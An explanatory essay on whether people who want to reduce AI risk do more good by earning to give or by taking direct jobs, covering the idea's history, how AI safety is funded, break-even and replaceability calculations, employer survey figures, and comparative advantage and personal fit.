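# Earning to give versus direct work for reducing AI risk

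## The two paths and the field they support

Advanced AI could do great harm because people misuse it or because it pursues goals its makers never intended. Someone can use their career to reduce this risk in two ways. Direct work means taking a job that should itself reduce the risk, such as one in research, policy, operations or grantmaking. Earning to give means choosing a job largely for its pay in order to donate a substantial part of that pay, in this case to people who do direct work. Which does more good depends on the person and on how much money and how many capable people the field already has.

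Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer in Boston, earned to give for years. According to *Earning to give*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he had a salary of $250,000 at Google and donated $125,000 of it. The head of a nonprofit might earn $65,000 at the time, so his donations would have covered nearly two such salaries. Over 13 years he and his wife, Julia Wise, gave away about $2 million, half of it to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.

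Julian Hazell took the direct route. He was a grantmaker, finding, judging and approving projects for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Hazell noticed that training fellowships had a good record in the field and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research nonprofit, start one. The institute had already considered the idea, and his advice and a grant tipped the decision, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. He contributed the idea and the judgement, not his own money, which is why grantmaking counts as direct work.

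80,000 Hours' *Defining 'Earning to Give'* (2015) uses the term only for people who deliberately pursue a high-earning career in order to do good through donations, and who give at least 20% of their income if they earn more than the average in rich countries. The organisation worried that people would apply the term more loosely as it spread. Its current guide puts the usual share at 20–50% of salary and adds that the job should be morally neutral or better.

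### Where the idea came from

Versions of the idea are centuries old. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told his congregations to "gain all you can, save all you can, give all you can". Kaufman traced the modern precursors in his blog post *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012). In 1996 the philosopher Peter Unger wrote that many academic lawyers do wrong by staying in their posts when they could join a corporate firm and give most of the pay to save children's lives. Jack Norris, a founder of the animal charity Vegan Outreach, made a similar case to vegans in 2004, and the essayist Brian Tomasik made it to activists in general in 2006.

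The idea became a movement's slogan in November 2011, when Will MacAskill, then a philosophy student at Oxford, wrote *Banking as an ethical career* (2011) for the university's Practical Ethics blog under the name Will Crouch. On the same day, he argued on BBC radio that a banker who gives can pay for several charity workers. About 40 people had already formed a community around the argument, which they named 80,000 Hours after the length of a working life. The interviewer, John Humphrys, objected that by this logic nobody should be a charity worker, an objection that 80,000 Hours' *Today Show* (2011) called a misunderstanding.

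At first the group called the idea "professional philanthropy". Kaufman complained in *Professional Philanthropy* (2012) that people took this to mean having a fortune and giving it away full time. Tomasik proposed "earning to give" on a mailing list, and by February 2013 MacAskill was using the term in *Wall St, Charity, and Saving the World* (Practical Ethics, 2013).

The examples from those years nearly all concern global poverty. Peter Singer, the philosopher who popularised the duty to help the distant poor, told a TED audience in 2013 that a successful financier could pay for perhaps five aid workers in developing countries, each doing about as much good as the financier would have done in person. The same year, the Washington Post interviewed Jason Trigg, who worked in finance. According to *Saving Lives, One Hedge Fund at a Time* (2013), the MIT Alumni Association's retelling, he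 bought malaria nets at $3 each.

The fullest statement is academic. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines Sophie, a graduate who can work as a doctor in the developing world for $50,000 a year or take a job that pays $150,000 and give away two thirds. He offers four arguments for the second job:

- Her donations would pay for someone to take her place and for another worker besides.
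- Money can go to the best charity there is, whereas a job ties her to whichever charity hires her. He cites an estimate that the best health programmes do 60 times as much good as the median one for the same resources.
- She can redirect her donations if she changes her mind about what matters most.
- If she turns the charity job down, the next-best candidate takes it. Suppose she would save ten lives a week and the replacement nine. Then her value over replacement, meaning what she adds beyond what would have happened without her, is one life a week.

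These effects multiply. MacAskill guesses, conservatively by his own account, that a typical graduate who earns to give could fund two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the benefit of her own charity work would have happened without her. On these guesses, earning to give would do 40 times as much good as working at the charity herself (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5).

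That number depends on its inputs, which were all favourable to giving in global poverty. Charities could use extra donations to buy more nets, and good applicants were competing for the jobs. MacAskill thought the argument held for almost any cause, since money can pay for most things. But if someone's alternative is a job at the organisation she would otherwise fund, the factor of ten disappears and 40 becomes 4. If she is also hard to replace, it falls towards 2. Around 2013, AI safety had few organisations that could take a donation and few people with relevant training, so the case for giving was much weaker there than the famous examples suggest.

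80,000 Hours soon pulled back from earning to give in general too. In 2015 it asked its own staff what share of altruistic graduates from good universities should aim to earn to give in the long term, and the median answer was 15%. Peter Hurford, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and time, thought the share should be nearer 50%, and perhaps as high as 80%.

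### Who does AI safety work, and who pays for it

The field is small, with on the order of a thousand full-time workers in 2025, or more if one includes academics who do relevant research under another label. They work for four kinds of employer, only some of which donors can fund.

| Employer | Examples | Who pays the salaries | What a donor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities; the research group FAR.AI | Mostly foundations and private donors | Give directly |
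| Universities | The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley | Universities, public research funds, philanthropic grants | Fund a research group or a post |
| AI companies | Safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Investors and customers | Nothing directly |
| Governments | The UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office | Taxpayers | Nothing directly |

Most of the organisations on the 80,000 Hours job board rely largely on grants, as does 80,000 Hours itself, whose main funder is Coefficient. This gives 80,000 Hours a good view of how grants work, and a reason to think well of them. Donations cannot add positions to safety teams inside companies, however, so a person can contribute inside those teams only by working there. The teams are tiny compared with the rest of the business. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reckoned that the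 people who work on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Donors do support government work indirectly. When states set up AI safety institutes, they needed hundreds of people who understood the technology and would accept public-sector pay. Many of the recruits had gained their experience in grant-funded fellowships and research programmes.

A nonprofit may refuse money from certain donors. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR says it has been stricter than this in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the large AI companies. Anyone who plans to earn to give from inside the AI industry should check their preferred recipient's policy before choosing a job, because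 that recipient may refuse donations from employees of the highest-paying company.

Donors also have their own preferences about what to fund. According to *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter, philanthropy to reduce extreme AI risk is unusually focused on technical problems, such as making opaque models explainable, rather than social ones. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), by contrast, a private donor concentrated on policy and advocacy groups.

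### How money becomes work

A donation reduces AI risk only if someone finds a project worth funding, the project hires people, and someone there supervises them. The uses for donations that FAR.AI lists in *Support our mission* all need staff as well as money: expanding its own research, supporting other researchers through its programmes and grants, and extending its policy events.

Individual grantmakers reviewed and approved every grant behind the organisations on the 80,000 Hours job board. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company with other offers in hand. Coefficient gave them seed funding and they founded an organisation. The money was available either way, but she thinks the grant would probably not have happened if the work had been slower or there had been fewer grantmakers.

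Money and people are partly substitutes and partly complements. They are substitutes where a donor can easily buy the labour. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a corporate lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and volunteers for a charity at tasks worth the minimum wage. One extra hour at the office would pay for 100 people to do those tasks. Money and people are complements where each is worth little without the other. Suppose a research group's only manager can supervise six people and now supervises five. The next $150,000 pays for a sixth researcher, but the $150,000 after that achieves almost nothing until the group finds a second manager. If no good manager is looking for work, a person who could do that job is worth far more to the group than another $150,000.

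Economists would describe the example in terms of the marginal dollar, which is the next dollar donated, valued by what it adds to what is already funded. An organisation is funding constrained when it is held back mainly by a lack of money, and talent constrained when it is held back mainly by a lack of suitable people. A field can be both at once, with advocacy groups short of money while funders search for grantmakers, and it can move from one state to the other as donors arrive. Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025, while all donors together gave about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours advises that earning to give makes most sense in areas that lack money more than people.

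### The exchange rate

To compare the two paths, 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer whether it would rather have you on staff or receive the money you could donate instead, say $30,000 a year. Suppose the director would rather have you unless you could give $100,000 a year. That amount is the exchange rate, the donations she considers worth as much as your work. By this measure, taking the job is better if you could give $30,000, and staying at Google is better if you could give Kaufman's $125,000.

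The figure a director names applies to one person in one post, and she might name a fifth as much for the next applicant. It also depends on whether she accounts for the salary she would save by not hiring you. A high figure can mean that people like you are scarce, or merely that the organisation has so much money that another $100,000 would hardly matter.

### People on both paths

Many people do some of each, though the director's question implies that a person must choose. A large share of the staff at 80,000 Hours have pledged 10% of their income to charity. Kaufman left Google in 2022 for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project to detect new pandemics early by monitoring wastewater. He and Wise still donate, though much less, and expect to do most of their good through their work. Transformer reports that one AI safety researcher gave $129,000 in 2025, more than he earned that year,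 mainly to American politicians who favour regulating AI.

Company stock further blurs the line between earning to give and direct work. Safety staff at the leading AI companies receive part of their pay in shares, and some have become rich without having set out to. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI employee, gave about $360,000 in 2025, more than ten times his total in any earlier year, because he had sold some of his OpenAI shares for the first time. The recipients he lists in *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025) include Lightcone ($100,000), a research group on the alignment of complex systems ($50,000) and an independent researcher ($100,000). He then decided that the best use of the next year's money was probably to hire research assistants for himself, which would make his giving part of his direct work.

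The sums at Anthropic are much larger. In January Fortune (2026) reported that all seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that other employees had committed shares that could be worth billions, which the company says it will match. Transformer estimated each founder's pledge at roughly $5.4 billion, based on the company's February valuation. In August Fortune (2026) compared the wealth that a stock market listing could bring Anthropic's staff with the results of the SpaceX listing, which left about 400 current and former employees with stakes above $100 million. Much of the Anthropic money was still on paper when these reports appeared, and much of it may go to malaria nets or election campaigns instead of AI safety.

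Under the definitions above, whether someone is doing direct work or earning to give depends on their motive. A safety researcher at Anthropic who would do the same job for half the pay is doing direct work, even if her shares make her rich. A colleague who writes billing software there so that he can donate his shares is earning to give.

### The evidence

Theory shows how to calculate when a donation is worth as much as a job. It also explains comparative advantage, which means being better suited to one path, relative to the other, than other people are. Funding records from 2012 onwards show how much money has been available. Surveys from 2017 to 2019 collected organisation leaders' exchange rates between donations and direct work, and later surveys and expert estimates updated these as funding changed. Hiring and grantmaking records show whether posts stay empty and money stays unspent.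 Pay data show how much direct workers earn and how much they forgo, and donation records show how few donors give most of the total. Follow-up studies track who keeps giving and who stays in direct work. Philosophers and their critics dispute whether anyone may take a harmful job in order to donate the pay. People who have changed paths have written about what it was like and whether they regret it.

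## Theory: calculating when a donation matches a job

A director who names an exchange rate has to estimate what you would achieve, what you would cost, whom she would hire instead, and what else she could do with the money, all at once. Estimating each separately is slower, but it shows where a figure of $100,000 or $1 million comes from and how much of it is guesswork.

### The break-even formula

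80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much* starts with the extra work an organisation gets done by hiring you rather than leaving the post empty. It then subtracts your salary, the management time you use and any other downsides, such as strain on the organisation's culture. Management time counts because your manager could have spent those hours on something else. The result is your net value, V₁.

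If the employer would otherwise have hired someone else, your contribution is V₁ minus that person's net value, V₂, calculated in the same way. If the post would have stayed empty, you subtract nothing. You will rarely know which, so let p be the chance that the employer would have hired the next-best candidate. Finally, let A be the value of whatever that candidate does instead, since she is free to do it only because you took the job. For each year in the post:

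Value of direct work = V₁ − p × (V₂ − A)

Now suppose you earn to give. Let G be how much more you donate each year than you would have from a nonprofit salary. Let r be the value of a dollar to the charity you choose, relative to a marginal dollar to the nonprofit, so r = 2 if the charity would do twice as much good with it. Let H be any harm your earning-to-give job does, measured in the same dollars, although many philosophers deny that donations can offset harm in this way.

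Value of earning to give = r × G − H

The two paths are equally good when:

G = (V₁ − p × (V₂ − A) + H) ÷ r

Suppose your net value in a job is $120,000 a year and the next-best candidate's is $80,000. If you turned the job down, there would be an even chance that the employer would hire her. If she didn't get the job, she would do other work worth $20,000. Taking the job is then worth $90,000 a year (120,000 − 0.5 × (80,000 − 20,000)). If the high-paying job does no harm and you would donate to the same employer, earning to give does more good when you can donate more than $90,000 a year. If you know of a charity that would do twice as much with the money, the threshold falls to $45,000.

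People easily forget r. As 80,000 Hours points out, if a director names a huge sum only because her organisation is rich, a donor can give to a group that is short of money instead.

One way to value a donation is to ask who could be hired with it. In draft notes on career choice, the researcher Paul Christiano (2013) imagines that you do work of value V, then quit for a job that pays S and spend the whole salary on hiring Alice. Alice would do work of value V′, and hiring her costs S′, the salary of the job she would give up. Your salary would pay for S ÷ S′ people like Alice, so quitting is better if V′ ÷ S′ is greater than V ÷ S. For example, if you could write ten useful papers a year or earn $300,000, and Alice could write eight or earn $160,000, your salary would pay for nearly two people like her, who would write 15 papers. But if Alice could also earn $300,000, your salary would pay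 for only her eight papers, fewer than the ten you could write yourself.

Christiano thought that many people who favoured earning to give had overlooked Alice's other options. They compared the $20 million that a talented graduate might earn over a career in finance or technology with the cost of employing a few researchers. But researchers that talented could also earn $20 million, and would have to love research to do it for several times less. Some people do, and Christiano knew many who had turned down double the salary for work they enjoyed. To hire them, though, a donor has to offer a job they find compelling as well as the money.

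### Why small differences in output matter

Subtracting the value of management time increases the relative differences between candidates. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with three candidates who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year. Each would take up a tenth of a manager's time, and the organisation values that tenth at $100,000. Leaving salaries aside, the candidates add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the next, but is worth five times as much to the organisation.

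Christiano made the same point more loosely when he wrote that a worker who does two thirds as much as another is worth much less than two thirds as much, and perhaps not worth paying at all. The weakest of these three candidates produces two thirds as much as the best.

In this example, it hardly matters whether the employer would otherwise fill the post. The best candidate adds $50,000 compared with an empty post and $40,000 compared with the runner-up, because the runner-up's work is worth only $10,000 more than the cost of managing her. If management cost only $20,000 a year for each person, the three candidates would add $130,000, $90,000 and $80,000. The best candidate would then add $130,000 if the post would otherwise stay empty, but only $40,000 if the runner-up would take it.

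Candidates also differ in how much management they need. If the best one works independently and needs half the usual management time, she adds $100,000 instead of $50,000. If the runner-up is a poor fit and needs 50% more than usual, she leaves the organisation $40,000 worse off than if the post were empty. All these sums are made up, and 80,000 Hours does not offer its own as estimates. But they illustrate how an employer with many good CVs can reasonably leave a job open.

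### Replaceability

Replaceability is the degree to which the good you do in a job would have happened without you. In MacAskill's example, Sophie saves ten lives a week, nine of which would have been saved without her. In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that your direct impact is typically close to zero. It withdrew that claim and apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), because it feared that it had put people off working at high-impact organisations, including its own. An employer often cannot find anyone else at the same salary, and when it can, its first choice may be much better than its second. The post still treats replaceability as a point in favour of earning to give, since very few people would donate 30% of the salary if they took the high-paying job in your place. However, it calls this a relatively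 weak argument, and puts more weight on the freedom to redirect donations and on some people being unusually good at making money.

In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) suggest measuring replaceability by dividing your real impact by your apparent impact. If a doctor appears to save 100 lives, but only ten more people would have died without her, her replaceability factor is 10%. Confusingly, a low factor means that you are easy to replace. Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours at the time, defined it this way so that you can multiply it by your apparent impact to get your real impact. He says the factor depends on diminishing returns as a profession grows, supply and demand for labour, differences in ability that pay does not reflect, and what the people you displace do next.

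80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability* uses supply and demand to work out how many jobs are added when one more person joins a profession. The newcomer lowers pay very slightly, which leads employers to create posts and some workers to leave. If a small fall in pay creates 30 posts and drives out ten workers, the newcomer adds 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or three quarters of a job. The answer is always between zero and one. It is close to zero for British barristers, because the profession limits training places, and probably below a half in banking, where workers can easily move to other industries. It is probably above a half in charities, because people who want to work there will accept lower pay.

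Small, specialised employers do not fit this model. They may use threshold hiring, taking anyone who is good enough and otherwise leaving the post open, so each suitable person adds nearly one job. Todd thought in 2020 that technical AI safety research worked like this, and that anyone above a certain standard could usually find a job while some groups had money for staff they could not find. In such cases, p in the formula would be close to zero.

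#### The gap between the first and second choice

Where the employer does have a second choice, her value depends on how ability varies among applicants. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019) simulated applicant pools of different sizes. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrank as the pool grew and levelled off at about 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the best one was a modest setback. The gap widened as the pool grew when ability followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far better than everyone else, as with incomes or academic citations.

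With a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the best applicant and the runner-up grows as more people apply, because a difference of 0.3 on the underlying normal scale becomes a ratio on the log-normal scale. The best applicant is about 35% better than the runner-up (e^0.3 ≈ 1.35), and a larger pool raises the level of both, so the same 35% is a larger gap. The result depends on how unequal ability is. When the simulation used a standard deviation of 0.4, the gap stayed the same however many people applied.

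It is unclear which version applies to AI safety work. 80,000 Hours cites evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine, but suspects that a few researchers produce far more than the rest. In practice, the gap is smaller for two reasons. For an organisation hiring ten people at once, the relevant gap is between the tenth and eleventh applicants, which in the log-normal simulation was a twentieth of the gap between the top two. Employers also misjudge people. When 80,000 Hours added random error to the employer's assessments, the gaps shrank because the top-rated applicant was sometimes just the luckiest.

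#### What the runner-up does instead

A job that attracts altruistic people also has altruistic runners-up, which makes A larger. Todd observes that the two effects balance, because you free a whole person to do something else useful if you are certain to be replaced, and you are responsible for everything you achieve if nobody would replace you.

Koehler objected that this works only if the runner-up has another comparable job to take. If AI safety has 100 good posts and you take the last one, the runner-up has no comparable post left. Todd replied that the runner-up can always earn to give, even if that only means taking a moderately paid job and donating 10%, but he accepted that A is then much smaller and you are more replaceable.

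The runner-up may also have different priorities from yours. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that if you take a job someone equally suitable would have done, you may mostly be advancing the priorities of the people you displace. If you care only about AI risk and the runner-up goes to work on malaria, A is zero by your values, however good her work is. A donation avoids this problem because you choose where it goes.

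### A worked case with employers' own figures

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people at a 2024 meeting of effective altruism leaders how much money they would want in exchange for having to hire their second choice instead of their first, which corresponds to V₁ − V₂, and for not filling the post at all, which corresponds to V₁. It did not ask about AI safety groups in particular.

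The question did not include a time period. To compare the answers with a yearly donation, we can assume that the person stays for three years, the period that 80,000 Hours used in an earlier survey.

| Average answer | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| The same, per year over three years | about $30,000 | about $152,000 |
| First choice instead of an empty post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
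| The same, per year over three years | about $91,000 | about $483,000 |

Suppose for now that A and H are zero and r is 1. Someone who could donate $150,000 a year then does more good by donating than by taking a junior post, whoever else might take the job. For a senior post, her donation and her work are worth almost exactly the same if the employer would otherwise hire its second choice. If the post would otherwise stay empty, her work is worth more than three times as much as her donation.

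For junior posts, where candidates have less to give, the choice can also depend on whether the job would otherwise be filled. Someone who could donate $60,000 a year should take the job if it would otherwise stay empty, and should donate if the employer's second choice is available. At these figures, the two options are equally good when the employer has about a 50% chance of hiring its second choice. For a senior candidate who could donate $300,000, they are equally good when that chance is about 55%.

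The result also depends on what the displaced candidate does instead. The senior figures imply that the second choice is worth about $332,000 a year to the employer. If she finds other work worth $100,000 to the same cause, the first choice contributes about $252,000 by taking the job, instead of $152,000.

The three-year stay is an assumption. If senior staff stay for five years, the figure for replacing the second choice falls to about $91,000 a year and the donation is worth more. If they stay for two, it rises to about $228,000 and the job is worth more. The result also depends on which average is used, because a few very high answers pull up the mean. The median gap between first and second choices was only $50,000 for junior posts and $225,000 for senior ones. Spread over three years, the senior median is $75,000 a year, half of what our donor could give. Rethink Priorities prefers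 the mean for judging the total value of many hires, but one person considering one job has more reason to look at the median.

It is also unclear whether respondents subtracted the salary they would save by leaving the post empty. If they did not, a junior hire with a salary of $60,000 is worth only about $31,000 a year rather than $91,000. Comparing two candidates avoids this problem because the employer would pay either one a similar salary.

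Taken at face value, the answers mean that an organisation's second choice is worth about two thirds as much as its first. The organisation would then be indifferent between having its first choice for about three and a half days a week and its second for five, at the same cost. This is believable for a research director, but much less so for a junior administrator picked from many applicants after a few tests.

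### A model of a whole career

Using the employer's figures means assuming that the organisation's work is valuable. A more ambitious approach is to calculate the value of the work from scratch. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety*, tried to do this as a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania choosing between AI safety and entrepreneurship. With help from an AI model, Hazem built a spreadsheet that estimates the expected number of lives a new researcher saves (the average over all possible outcomes) and the donation to GiveWell's charities that would save as many.

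The model multiplies a chain of inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Attributed by mistake to Samotsvety, a forecasting group |
| Share of that risk removed by each doubling of research | 5% | A suggestion in a forum comment |
| Working years | 3.6 | Graduation in 2029, human-level AI around 2033 |
| The student's share of the research | 1.7 of about 15,000 researcher-years | Norwegian data on academics' output, adjusted for inexperience |
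| Part of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% | Hazem's judgement |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Future births, allowing for other causes of extinction and a 50% chance of recovery |
| Cost of saving a life | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of $3,000–$5,500 |

Hazem raises the estimated cost of saving a life to about $5,400, because advanced AI might soon make a donation to global health redundant or cut short the lives it saved. By this estimate, a new researcher does as much good as someone who gives GiveWell's charities $5.1 million a year.

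Hazem uses lower-bound reasoning, a method from MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. You choose pessimistic values, and if the result still beats the alternative, you don't need to know the true ones. This works only if every input is pessimistic. The 0.75% comes close, though superforecasters (people with excellent records at prediction) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which would halve the result. The 5% and the 30% are guesses, and nobody knows whether they are too low or too high.

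The published figure is also about twice what the inputs in the table give. Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling. Multiplying this by the other inputs gives roughly 1,650 lives, or $2.5 million a year at $5,400 a life. The post does not explain the difference.

#### Which input drives the result

The inputs multiply, so doubling any of them doubles the answer, and the inputs that could plausibly be furthest from the truth matter most. A member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's estimate of the risk was 25%, 33 times the figure in the spreadsheet. Using that estimate would raise the result to well over $100 million a year. Hazem acknowledged the mistake, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Counting only the eight billion people alive today would cut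 the result from $5.1 million to about $450,000.

The effect of research on risk is the weakest part of the calculation, because there is no evidence for any particular value. Jordan Taylor's 2022 post, *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, presented a forerunner of Hazem's model, and a reply to the post questioned the assumption of a fixed gain for each doubling of the field. At 5% per doubling, a field 100 times larger would remove less than a third of the risk. Someone who thinks that a single excellent research group might solve the problem, and that most others will contribute nothing, would reject a fixed gain per doubling at any percentage.

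The value could be negative. Michael Dickens, who commented on the post, believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, commented that the whole difficulty is making sure your impact is positive. Hazem suggested modelling this as a 90% chance that research reduces the risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance that it raises it by as much. The average reduction is then 8%, so the answer falls by only a fifth, but even odds would make the career worth nothing.

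Another rough model gives results that differ by a factor of 25,000 depending on its assumptions. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* values a year's work at £62.5 million on its middle assumptions, which include a 50% chance that the field cuts the risk by 5%. With a 1% chance of a 1% cut, and more cautious values for the other inputs, a year's work saves about one life, which the post values at £2,500.

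#### Comparing with donations to AI safety

Hazem compares a career in AI safety with donations to global health, to persuade readers who doubt that AI is dangerous. Someone who already wants to reduce AI risk would donate to AI safety instead, which changes the answer. The size of the risk, the effect of research and the number of people at stake raise the value of a funded researcher as much as the value of your own work, so they cancel out.

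In Hazem's model, the student adds 1.7 researcher-years, of which 30%, or about 0.5, would not have happened otherwise. Suppose that $150,000 pays for a year of work by an average researcher. A donor could then match the student's whole career with about $77,000, or $21,000 a year. If only 30% of the work the donor funds is additional too, the donor would have to give about $71,000 a year. Many engineers could afford that, and none would need to give $5.1 million. These estimates assume that money can buy another year of average research. If good researchers are scarce and the existing groups already have enough money, it cannot, and the student's work is worth far more than these donations.

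The timing also favours the donor here. The student cannot start until 2029, and Hazem assumes that research stops mattering once human-level AI arrives. If it arrives before then, the student contributes nothing, whereas someone with a salary could already have been funding researchers.

This cancellation is also relevant to Todd's advice to pay little attention to replaceability. He argued that replaceability might change your impact by 50%, which is small next to the uncertainty about which organisations matter. That is reasonable for someone choosing between causes. But someone choosing between working for an organisation and donating to it faces the same uncertainty about the organisation either way, so replaceability may be the largest remaining difference between the two options.

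### Which terms anyone can measure

Job offers and tax returns show salaries and donations. An employer can log the hours its managers spend on each employee, though it has to guess what those hours would otherwise have achieved. The employer also knows whether it has left similar posts empty before, which makes p fairly easy to estimate, and 80,000 Hours recommends asking what it would do if it could not hire you. Finding A would require asking runners-up a year later what they were doing.

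*How Substitutable Are Workers* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) examined how ordinary firms in Germany responded to 34,000 unexpected worker deaths, which are useful to study because the firms did not choose who left or when. On average, the remaining workers' pay rose, with the gains concentrated among colleagues in the same occupation, and they became more likely to stay. The firms evidently found it expensive to hire replacements from outside. This supports placing a high value on existing employees, who have already been hired and trained, but not on applicants. Similarly, 80,000 Hours argues that if hiring takes a month of senior staff time that the organisation values at $100,000, an existing employee is worth $100,000 more than an equally good person it has not yet found.

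Output is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how much a research paper reduced the risk of catastrophe. People usually rely on employers' opinions instead, but Christiano argued that employers have a conflict of interest. An employer who hires you gets what you produce, but if you donate instead, it cannot be sure that you will continue or that you will give to it. It therefore has reason to prefer your work even when your money would do more good. Christiano suggested asking instead about the people it would hire with the money and how well they suit the job compared with you.

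80,000 Hours drafted a question to avoid several of these problems. A genie offers either to create an applicant who is as much better than the next-best one as the director's last hire appeared to be, or to give a sum of money to whichever organisations or people she names. Because the money can go anywhere, a director whose own organisation is already rich has no reason to name an inflated figure. But 80,000 Hours admits that the more complicated a question becomes, the less people can rely on their intuition to answer it.

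## Theory: comparative advantage and personal fit

The break-even formula compares a person's direct work with their own donations. When several people share a goal, some can do direct work while others earn to give, so the best choice for each person also depends on what they would give up compared with the others.

Suppose Asha and Ben both want to reduce AI risk. A nonprofit values Asha's work at $600,000 a year and Ben's at $300,000, after subtracting the cost of employing them. If they took well-paid jobs instead, Asha could donate $200,000 a year and Ben $150,000. Asha is better at both. If the nonprofit has plenty of money, they should both work there and add $900,000 between them. But if the nonprofit would run short unless one of them earned, it should be Ben. The pair would then contribute $750,000 (600,000 + 150,000), compared with $500,000 (300,000 + 200,000) if Asha earned. Asha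 would donate $50,000 more than Ben, but the nonprofit would get $300,000 less in work.

Ben gives up $2 worth of direct work for each dollar he donates, while Asha gives up $3 worth, so Ben has a comparative advantage in earning.

### How the right split moves with funding

These sums count a donated dollar as worth one dollar of the nonprofit's valuation. If a large funder leaves the field, good projects go unfunded, so a donated dollar does more. The table shows what the pair contributes as the value of a donated dollar rises, measured in the nonprofit's original dollars.

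| Who earns to give | Donated dollar worth $1 | Worth $2.50 | Worth $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Ben only | $750,000 | $975,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Asha only | $500,000 | $800,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Both | $350,000 | $875,000 | $1,400,000 |

Ben should switch to earning to give once a donated dollar is worth more than $2 (300,000 ÷ 150,000), and Asha only once it is worth more than $3 (600,000 ÷ 200,000). Between those values, Ben should earn to give and Asha should do direct work. If a new funder arrives and the value falls back to $1.50, Ben should return to direct work, even though neither his talents nor his salary has changed.

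The same method works for any number of people. The first to earn to give should be those whose direct work is worth the least relative to what they could donate. Their donations fill the most urgent funding gaps, which makes each further dollar worth less, so the field settles into a mix of people earning to give and people doing direct work.

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, written in 2018, applies comparative advantage to a community that has to pay its own workers. Its example has 30 people like Carlie, who can do 3 units of good a year or donate $4, and 30 like Dave, who can do 1 unit or donate $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn to give, their $60 pays for all the Carlies, who do 90 units of good. If 20 Carlies earn to give instead, their $80 pays for the other 40 people, who do only 60 units. The Daves should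 therefore earn to give, even though each Carlie could donate twice as much.

An outside donor could pay for Daves to move to direct work. Each move costs the community $4, because it loses Dave's $2 donation and has to pay him $2. A gift of $20 lets five Daves switch, and $120 lets all 30 switch. After that, another dollar achieves nothing until someone recruits a 61st person. A real field would reach this point more gradually, but a donor's money can still be very useful one year and nearly useless a few years later.

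### Personal fit

The value of Asha's work depends on how much a typical person would achieve in her post and on how she would compare with that person. The second factor is her personal fit, which 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines as the ratio of your long-term productivity in a job to the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. If Asha's work would be worth $600,000 and a typical person's $400,000, her fit is 1.5.

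Because fit multiplies the value of the job, it can outweigh large differences between jobs. If you would be average in one job and in the top 30% in another, and the top 30% produce twice as much as average, the second job is better unless the first is typically more than twice as valuable. The gaps between people may be even bigger. 80,000 Hours quotes a study of expert performance that found the most prolific 10% in a field made about half of all contributions, and the least productive half about 15%. Some of this is luck, since two equally able researchers can choose equally promising questions and one question can turn out to be much easier.

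To estimate your fit, you can start with your record. If half of your graduate class goes into academia and you were in the top quarter, you might guess that you would be in the top half of academics. You can then ask people who have hired for the job what makes someone good at it and how you compare. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* recommends averaging at least five such opinions, because even professionals predict performance badly. It cites a meta-analysis of the tests that employers use:

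| Selection method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of relevant experience | 0.07 |

Even the best method, a structured interview, accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in performance (0.42² ≈ 0.18). The organisation's older article gave correlations of 0.5 to 0.65 for the best predictors, so the evidence now looks weaker. A student wondering whether she would make a good researcher also lacks an employer's knowledge of the job and ability to compare applicants.

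Trying the work is more informative, and 80,000 Hours suggests starting with the quickest tests. A person first reads about the job for two to five hours, then talks to someone who does it. If it still looks promising, they spend about 20 hours talking to three more people and reading a book or two. Next, they do a project that takes one to four weeks, such as applying for jobs or trying a small piece of the work. They commit to an internship or a degree, which could take two months to two years, only after that. 80,000 Hours suggests stopping when further tests no longer change the person's best guess.

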